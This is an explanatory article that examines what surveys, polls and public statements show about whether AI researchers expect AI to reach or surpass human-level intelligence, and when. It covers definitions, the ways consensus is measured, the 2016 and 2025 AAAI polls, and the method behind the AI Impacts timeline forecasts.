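# Do "many scientists" believe AI will surpass human intelligence? What surveys and statements of researchers show

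## What does the claim say, and what would count as a consensus?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that requires intelligence when people do it, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Researchers have argued since the field began in the 1950s over whether machines will one day match or surpass human minds. People in politics and the press now argue about this too, and they often rely on the claim that "many scientists believe AI will surpass human intelligence". Some add "and endanger humanity".

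Several groups have tried to find out what researchers believe about AI through surveys and forecasting exercises. Their results often seem to contradict each other, partly because they asked different people different questions. The claim that "many scientists" believe AI will surpass human intelligence is vague enough to fit nearly all of these results.

### Four claims in one sentence

A speaker who uses the sentence may mean any of these:

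- Human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work, is possible.
- People will in fact build it.
- It will arrive by a certain date, say 2040.
- It will be dangerous.

Anyone who expects human-level AI by 2040 must also think that it is possible and that people will build it. But someone can think it is possible without expecting people to build it, or expect them to build it later than 2040. Whether it would be dangerous is a separate question.

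Maria, a hypothetical researcher, trains language models at a university. She thinks the brain is a physical system and sees no reason why a machine could not do what it does. She also thinks the commercial reward is so large that somebody will eventually build such a machine. But she rejects the 2040 date, because she expects today's methods to stall and the machine to arrive next century. She also rejects the claim that it will endanger humanity, because the slow progress would give engineers time to learn how to control such systems. A journalist could correctly count Maria among the scientists who believe AI will surpass human intelligence, but would misreport her by adding "and endanger humanity".

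Matching human intelligence and surpassing it are different events. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, because engineers can copy a program exactly, speed it up and give it more memory as computers improve. It also allows that human-level AI could turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. So even someone who firmly believes that AI will become very capable can be unsure how it would affect the world.

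The danger claim is also ambiguous because a probability of catastrophe may or may not assume that human-level AI arrives. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The researcher's probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI built by 2050 is then 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%. A headline could accurately give the researcher's view as either 10% or 4%.

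### What each word leaves open

"Many" can mean a large number or a large share, and in a large profession a large number can be a tiny share. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, give the example of the Discovery Institute, an American group that has collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists who dissent from the theory of evolution. The group counts surgeons and civil engineers as scientists. By that definition the world has at least 10 million scientists, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. "Many scientists doubt evolution" is therefore true as a count, but it gives no reason to doubt evolution.

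"Scientists" could mean people who publish at machine-learning conferences, all computer scientists, physicists with an interest in the subject, or the staff of frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). Vickers and colleagues surveyed only people with a post at a university or similar institution and a doctorate or its equivalent. They left out industry because they had no easy way to identify scientists there and no public email addresses for them. That omission is tolerable in a survey about a virus, but in a survey about AI it would exclude the people who build the leading models. Including them would also be a problem, because the people who work most closely with the technology have a stake in it.

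Someone who "believes" AI will surpass human intelligence may be certain of it, think it more likely than not, or see a one-in-ten chance and call it a real possibility. Survey results can change greatly with the degree of certainty a question demands. When Vickers and colleagues asked scientists at CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, 78% agreed. Six months later, they asked there whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The researchers suspect that "beyond reasonable doubt" reads awkwardly in Argentina, and that an invitation from a philosopher had prompted people to think about doubt in general. Wording can certainly have as large an effect on answers about machines that do not exist yet.

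"Surpass" is the hardest word in the claim to define. If it means doing better on some tasks, AI has already surpassed humans. Genewein and colleagues describe AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as superhuman in their single domains. They also cite OpenAI's 2026 proof, found with AI, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

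A claim about most or all tasks needs a human standard for comparison, but *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools. Researchers choose a standard anyway, and many of them use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with high scores for knowledge and very low ones for long-term memory. An early definition quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also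 required a reasonable degree of "self-understanding", which most later definitions have dropped.

Other definitions are based on economic work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that requires AI to do "most economically valuable work" at or above the human level. It also lists "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A later series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts used the same term for a higher standard, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two surveys can therefore report different dates for "HLMI" even if their respondents agree.

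### Superintelligence, existential risk and averages

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Bostrom, an intellect whose mental abilities are far above those of people "in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because better tools keep making people more capable, so the human standard would otherwise rise indefinitely. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence and use it to match another.

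Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such an outcome. People who use the term differ on which outcomes count, what period the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that someone builds human-level AI. Their estimates also vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

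Because the answers are so far apart, the choice of average matters. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five researchers give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, although four of the five gave 10% or less. The one very worried researcher raises the mean a lot but has little effect on the median. The median also has a practical advantage for dates, because it can still be calculated when a respondent answers "never", whereas the mean cannot.

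### How researchers measure a consensus

A scientific consensus is agreement by a large majority of the relevant experts on a stated claim, based on evidence they share. It does not have to be unanimous. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller points to the few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS. Medical research, treatment and teaching are all based on the view that it does, and Miller still calls this a consensus.

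There is also no official percentage of agreement that counts as a consensus. In medicine, panels of experts write treatment guidelines. According to *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting such exercises, no gold standard exists for the threshold, and panels should choose one beforehand and explain their choice. One survey of dental experts, *1st Global Consensus for Clinical Guidelines*, defined "consensus" as more than 75% agreement and "strong consensus" as more than 95%.

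Vickers and colleagues took a more practical approach and measured agreement with a statement about COVID-19 that hardly any scientist doubts. They sent it to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 93.2% of the 6,807 who replied agreed. They suggest that the rest included people who ticked "neutral" to avoid answering, people who hold that science never puts anything beyond doubt, and a few who enjoy being contrary. So a settled fact scores about 93% on a survey of this kind, which is below the dental experts' threshold for a strong consensus. Dropping the neutral votes or giving double weight to "strongly agree" also changes the score. For that reason, Vickers and colleagues would compare a new result with a baseline from the same method instead of treating any single percentage as the mark of a consensus.

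The best-documented scientific consensus is in climate science. It concerns a narrow claim, that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and researchers have tested agreement on it in three ways.

One way to measure consensus is to count papers. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts and found none that disagreed with the consensus position, according to the US government's climate site in *Isn't there a lot of disagreement among climate scientists about global warming?*. A 2013 count covered 11,944 abstracts. Of these, 4,014 took a position on the cause of warming, and 97% of those attributed it to humans, according to *Consensus on consensus* (2016). Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 and excluded 282 that were not climate research. Four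 of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical, which gives 99.85% agreement if papers that took no position count as agreeing. Without those papers, 849 remain and the figure is 99.53%. Lynas and colleagues defend counting them, arguing that a researcher who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without mentioning that doubt.

That defence does not apply to AI. A paper on faster image recognition does not address whether machines will surpass human intelligence, so its author's silence on the question is not evidence either way.

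Another way to measure consensus is to ask specialists. A 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman found 80% agreement among Earth scientists and 97.4% among those actively publishing on climate, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey in *Consensus revisited* (2021), sending 10,929 invitations and receiving 2,780 replies. Agreement ranged from 91% to 100% depending on how they defined an expert. It was 98.7% among 153 people whose publications confirmed their expertise, and 100% among those with 20 or more recent climate papers. The increase with expertise matters more than the highest figure, because it suggests that people agree as a result of knowing the evidence.

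The remaining way to establish a consensus is formal assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has experts review the whole literature and agree on a wording. According to Monash Lens, its wording on human-caused warming went from "very likely" in 2007 to "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" in 2021. The experts have to state how sure they are and justify it with the published research, which no questionnaire requires.

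### Why a head count is not enough

People can agree for bad reasons. Miller recalls a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists presented a united front while disagreeing sharply over safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when its members use the same standards of evidence, several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the members come from varied backgrounds, so that one shared bias cannot explain their agreement. All three conditions are matters of degree. Climate science meets the second condition well, since temperature records, the physics of carbon dioxide and the chemistry of ancient ice support the same conclusion.

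Durham University's *Do aliens exist?* reports that 86.6% of the 521 astrobiologists who answered a 2024 survey agreed that extraterrestrial life of at least a basic kind likely exists, and fewer than 2% disagreed. That is a consensus by the dental experts' rule, but the astrobiologists had no example of such life to study. They judged it likely by reasoning from what they know about planets and chemistry, and one discovery or a better argument could change that judgement.

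Any agreement about human-level AI is more like agreement among astrobiologists than among climatologists. Nobody has yet examined a machine that surpasses people across the board, so researchers reason from trends, theory and the behaviour of existing systems. Their conclusions may still be correct. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, some eighty years before anything like a consensus formed. Cotra, who is very worried about AI, would call his argument both speculative and correct. She doubts that evidence on AI's dangers will ever be as robust as the evidence on greenhouse gases, but thinks a consensus strong enough to support technical standards could still form in time. Some who are more alarmed than most concede that it has not formed yet. *But experts don't all agree about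 the risks!*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction, describes the lack of agreement as a sign of "an immature technical field".

### What evidence there is for AI, and how to test it

Four kinds of evidence bear on what AI researchers think:

- Author surveys send a questionnaire to people who have published at leading AI venues.
- Forecasting panels ask selected people, sometimes with a proven record of accurate predictions, to put probabilities on future events.
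- Interviews draw out a few researchers' reasons at length but cannot measure shares.
- Signed statements show who endorses a text and leave unknown how many others would have refused.

Any claim that rests on them has to answer the same questions:

1. Which claim? It should be clear whether the experts were judging possibility, arrival, a date or danger, under what definition, and with how much certainty.
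2. Which experts? This means the people who replied as well as those who received the invitation.
3. What share? A count of supporters needs the size of the group from which they came.
4. On what evidence? Experts who have examined the same data and reached the same conclusion offer more than experts whose separate guesses happen to be close.

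## Do researchers expect human-level AI to be built at all?

Most AI researchers who have answered this question in surveys expect human-level AI at some point. The share who say it will never come has ranged from about 4% to 41%, depending on who answered and what they had to rule out.

### How many say "never"?

The 41% comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the field's founding workshop there. Participants voted on the earliest date by which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom (2016), who got the unpublished results from the organisers, report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that 50 of the 123 voters chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". Because the question covered "every other aspect" of intelligence, someone who thought a machine could do any job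 but could never grieve had a reason to vote "never".

In their own survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom set an easier standard: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, and respondents could answer "never" for each. Of 170 respondents, 2 answered "never" for 10%, 7 (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Answering "never" for 50% is closest to saying "probably never". A respondent who answered "never" only for 90% may still have thought such a machine 80% likely to be built eventually.

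From the same survey's list of research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, picked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At least 23 of them cannot have ticked "never" for the 50% chance, so they either contradicted themselves or read the option in a way the researchers had not intended. Some of those who named a year chose a very remote one, which pulled the mean date for a 50% chance up to 2081, compared with a median of 2040.

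Larger surveys also give distant dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance by 2164 in their 2022 survey, and by 2116 in the survey a year later. A University College London survey asked about AGI without dates, and 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to it while 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Those who disagreed may still think AGI is possible.

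### Etzioni's poll of 2016

The "never" figure from one survey started a public dispute. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows usually have a decade or more of significant work behind them. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question began with a version of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that included social skills, followed by: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

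Eighty Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose "never".

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the Fellows as agreeing with him. The bioethics site BioEdge then reported that 92% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That phrase was Etzioni's, not the Fellows', and the option on the form was "In more than 25 years".

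Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the poll had no question about threats. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was worried even though he had ticked "more than 25 years". They added that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also overstate the result, because a Fellow who thought superintelligence merely probable had no better option to choose. In the poll, one in four of these 80 senior researchers ruled out superintelligence, but that is a much higher standard than human-level AI, and some of the 20 may have expected machines to match people without surpassing them.

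### The AAAI survey of 2025

Etzioni and Russell later sat on a panel of 24 researchers that AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, picked to report on the state of the field. AAAI (2025) published their report, *Future of AI Research*, in March, along with a survey of the society's wider community.

The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Most (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half (53%) were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The percentages on AGI may therefore be based on fewer than 475 people.

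In the AGI result that made the news, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording. Scaling up usually means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The other answers on AGI drew less attention. According to TechSpot, 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if a private company developed it, and 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist.

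Journalists drew broader claims from the 76% figure. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a judgment on large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT. Ukrainska Pravda's *Researchers warn* said AGI is "still a long way off".

### Why the 76% is not a forecast of late AGI

The question was about only one route to AGI. Maria, the hypothetical researcher who expects today's methods to stall and human-level AI to arrive next century, would have answered "unlikely". So would a colleague who thinks bigger models are a waste of money but expects a new learning algorithm to produce human-level AI by 2032, and a philosopher who thinks AGI is impossible. The 76% figure doesn't distinguish between these views.

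Many respondents seemed to have another route in mind. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents that perform at the human level or beyond.

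A respondent who calls something "unlikely" may also still give it a fair chance. For example, she could give scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and, if scaling fails, give all other methods together a 40% chance by the same date. Her overall probability of AGI by 2040 would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. She would belong to the 76% even though she thinks AGI by 2040 is more likely than not.

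The phrase "current approaches" also has no fixed meaning. In early 2025 it could mean just ever larger models trained on text. It could also include reasoning models, which were then only months old and spend extra computing time on a problem before they answer, or it could mean neural networks of every kind. Doubting that any kind of neural network can lead to human-level AI is a much stronger position than doubting that larger text models can.

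Methods have changed since, which makes the answers even harder to interpret. *Position*, a May 2026 paper, accepts that scaling works but sees diminishing returns, and argues that the way forward is agentic AI, in which models act over many steps instead of one large model doing everything. If a team of agents built on language models reached AGI, people who had answered "likely" and those who had answered "unlikely" could both claim to have been right.

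Some of the reasons respondents gave in 2025 also no longer hold. They told Live Science that benchmark scores had plateaued and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. GPT-5 came out later that year. By September 2026 a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

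So the 76% is good evidence that a largely academic group doubted the AI companies' main strategy in early 2025, but we can infer little from it about whether or when they expected AGI.

### The case that language models will not be enough

There are serious arguments for doubting that scaling up language models will produce human-level AI. Their best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. In early 2025 he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, read the AAAI result as support for him. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative, and he still calls language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

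LeCun set out the argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to Ifeng's *"AI godfather" Yann LeCun* (2026). He said that language models learn to predict the next word, which works very well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable. Most information in the real world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere without human help, or a robot that can do a task with no training. LeCun therefore wants "world models", which learn physical regularities and causes and use them to predict what an action will do. He told the BBC in July that robots do not understand the physical world as well as rats do, and that language models will not lead even to animal-level intelligence, according to an Arabic version of the interview, al-Karmi's *AI 'is not intelligent'*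 (2026).

Other researchers stress how inefficiently the models learn. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that people generalise from a few examples because they form compact abstractions, while language models mostly store a vast collection of special cases. Russell similarly told Live Science that today's networks are like "a glorified lookup table" with gaps, and said this is why ordinary human players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

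LeCun's argument is strongest if human-level AI has to cook, drive and fix pipes. It is weaker if the standard is intellectual work, since a system that never learns to drive could still outdo every scientist at that. LeCun also has a company to promote, as do the heads of the frontier labs. Results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge the inefficiency argument. The test puts AI agents into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, and they have to work out the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. That looks a lot like fast learning, though the environments are far simpler than a kitchen, and the test's makers warn that a top score does not prove AGI.

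A few people go further than LeCun and say that no method will produce AGI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay from October, defends the claim that AGI is impossible against two objections. One is that brains are physical systems and computers can in principle do whatever a physical system does. The essay concludes that this argument "establishes nothing". It makes a fair point about the neural network theorems cited in support of the argument, because proving that a suitable network exists does not show how to find it. But refuting an argument that AGI is possible does not show that AGI is impossible, and for that the essay relies on an earlier book.

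The other objection is that benchmark scores keep rising, and the essay replies that audits have found serious flaws in the benchmarks. That reply does not address other kinds of results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old mathematical conjecture.

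### Passed, near or far?

As of late 2026, the evidence on whether AI has "surpassed" people is mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of how well agents automate work. The answer depends on whether one looks at AI's best results or its worst, and on whether one judges a single system or all of them together. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, for example, came from a stronger internal model, not from Astra.

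Some researchers say the threshold is behind us. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, conclude that "by reasonable standards" the answer is yes, in the words that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Their method, as Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises it, is to judge machines as we judge each other, by increasingly demanding evidence:

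- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The second is expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever achieve.

They hold that leading models have met the first two and that general intelligence does not require the third. Their claim that AI has matched people is weaker than a claim that it has surpassed them.

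Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the arrival of AGI even earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He treats generality and skill as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said more bluntly in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Both have products to sell, and AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

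Very few researchers firmly hold that AGI has arrived, according to *Position*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the claim because success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's 2019 explanation for this, which is that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general ability to reason. Marcus and Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

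Others think human-level AI is close. Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser what they think AI still lacks. Joscha Bach wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. Neither criticism implies that human-level AI is far off. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. People who reason this way give more weight to how fast models' failures are disappearing than to the failures that remain.

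LeCun grants that language models excel at code and mathematics, and he agrees with Agüera y Arcas about what they can do. But he expects the rest of intelligence to need a different kind of system. On that view, another year of record scores in mathematics would bring human-level AI hardly any closer.

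## When do researchers expect it?

The best-known survey of AI researchers produced two very different forecasts. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the group's averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked another group about every occupation, and that group's forecast reached 50% in 2116.

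Both answers are now three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran another round in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. News coverage of a newer survey of AI researchers, in November 2026, focused on their views on policy. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

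The researchers who gave the 2047 and 2116 dates therefore answered before the first reasoning models came out. Some forecasters have changed their estimates a lot since then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company will prefer a research staff made up of AIs to the best human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows the work. But they are a handful of specialists, and nobody knows how far the thousands of researchers surveyed in 2023 have shifted their estimates in the same direction.

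### The early surveys

The first surveys were small, and most respondents were attending a conference on the subject. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, and most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. The median date by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2050.

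In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to a wider group: participants in two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI society and the hundred most cited authors in the field. The combined median estimate was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

For its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts instead wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences where most papers have nothing to do with AGI. The averaged forecasts of the 259 who answered the question about HLMI gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2019 another team surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences and got a median forecast of 2060 for machines that can do almost all the tasks people can do now, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

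AI Impacts set a much higher standard for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom had, and the two surveys reached different kinds of people. The 21-year gap between their forecasts could therefore come from the question, the respondents or both, so it doesn't show that researchers became more cautious between 2013 and 2016.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues repeated the AI Impacts survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, with nearly identical questions. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 took part. In 2023 they contacted everyone they could reach who had published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15% of those contacted took part, a total of 2,778 people.

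Each question went to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. The 2023 analysis used 1,714 answers about HLMI, which covers all tasks, and 774 about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers all occupations.

When estimating the arrival of HLMI, respondents were supposed to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also supposed to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody used them for it, and to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears a world war or a collapse of research funding in the 2030s was supposed to leave that risk out of her estimate, so she may expect HLMI later than her answer suggests.

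"Every task" includes physical ones. A machine that outperforms every scientist and lawyer but can't wire a house would not count as HLMI, although it would count as AGI under many definitions. The same respondents might have named an earlier date for AI that matches people only at intellectual work.

The FAOL question applied the same standard to jobs, and it too told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

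The results of the three surveys were as follows:

| Averaged forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of existing moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the next survey, about fourteen months later. Measured from the date of each survey, the wait fell from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in the next survey.

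The change is too large to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the years people had given for a 50% chance, excluding the most extreme answers, and found that the expected wait had shrunk by about 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). The change isn't due to the four added venues either, because in 2023 the HLMI dates of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from everyone else's by about three months.

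ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and so did two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Either could have changed respondents' minds, and the data cannot show how much of any change came from new evidence rather than a shift in mood.

Their short-range forecasts moved much less. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks on the list since 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023. The 10% date for HLMI was also two years later in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers mainly changed their view of the distant milestones in 2023, so these surveys do not fit the popular story that they keep bringing all their dates forward.

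### How three answers become one date

The year 2047 is calculated from the responses and need not match any respondent's answer. Each person gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. Maria, the hypothetical researcher who expects human-level AI next century, might answer 40, 90 and 200 years in the first format.

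Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers set the curve's shape and how far it stretches into the future. For each person, they chose the pair that minimized the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three points.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's points exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found some bad misfits. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, however, the averaged forecast hardly changed.

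The last step is to average the curves. Let F₁(t) be the first respondent's probability that HLMI is feasible by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to the nth. The aggregate forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the "50% date" is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

Averaging the years people named gives absurd results, because Grace and colleagues recorded the answer "never" as 100 million years. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was 784,000 years, and about three "nevers" among four hundred respondents are enough to produce a number that large. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because a "never" counts as roughly 0% in every year that matters.

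Averaging probabilities can also mislead. Suppose five researchers are sure that human-level AI will arrive in the 2030s, and five others are sure that it will arrive in the 2080s. For 2040, the first five give a 100% probability that it has arrived and the others give 0%, so the average is 50%, and it stays there until 2080. An analyst who wants a single date might take the middle of that flat stretch and report that experts expect human-level AI around 2060, even though all ten are certain that it will not arrive then.

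The "expert forecast" in this example is also very unstable, because a single change of mind among ten people can move the date by more than forty years. Suppose each researcher spreads the probability evenly over the chosen decade. The average then reaches 50% in about 2038 if one person moves from the late group to the early one, and in about 2082 if one person moves the other way.

The real answers about FAOL look similar. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves give for 2080 and 2100, and found one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. In his reconstruction of the original method, the averaged FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in about 2110 and 80% only in 2843. When a curve rises that slowly, a small change in opinion shifts the 50% date by decades. That probably helps explain why the FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and 48 years earlier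 by 2023. The samples were also small, with 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

For HLMI, the same three points fall in 2031, 2047 and 2110. These answers also vary widely, but they do not form two distinct groups.

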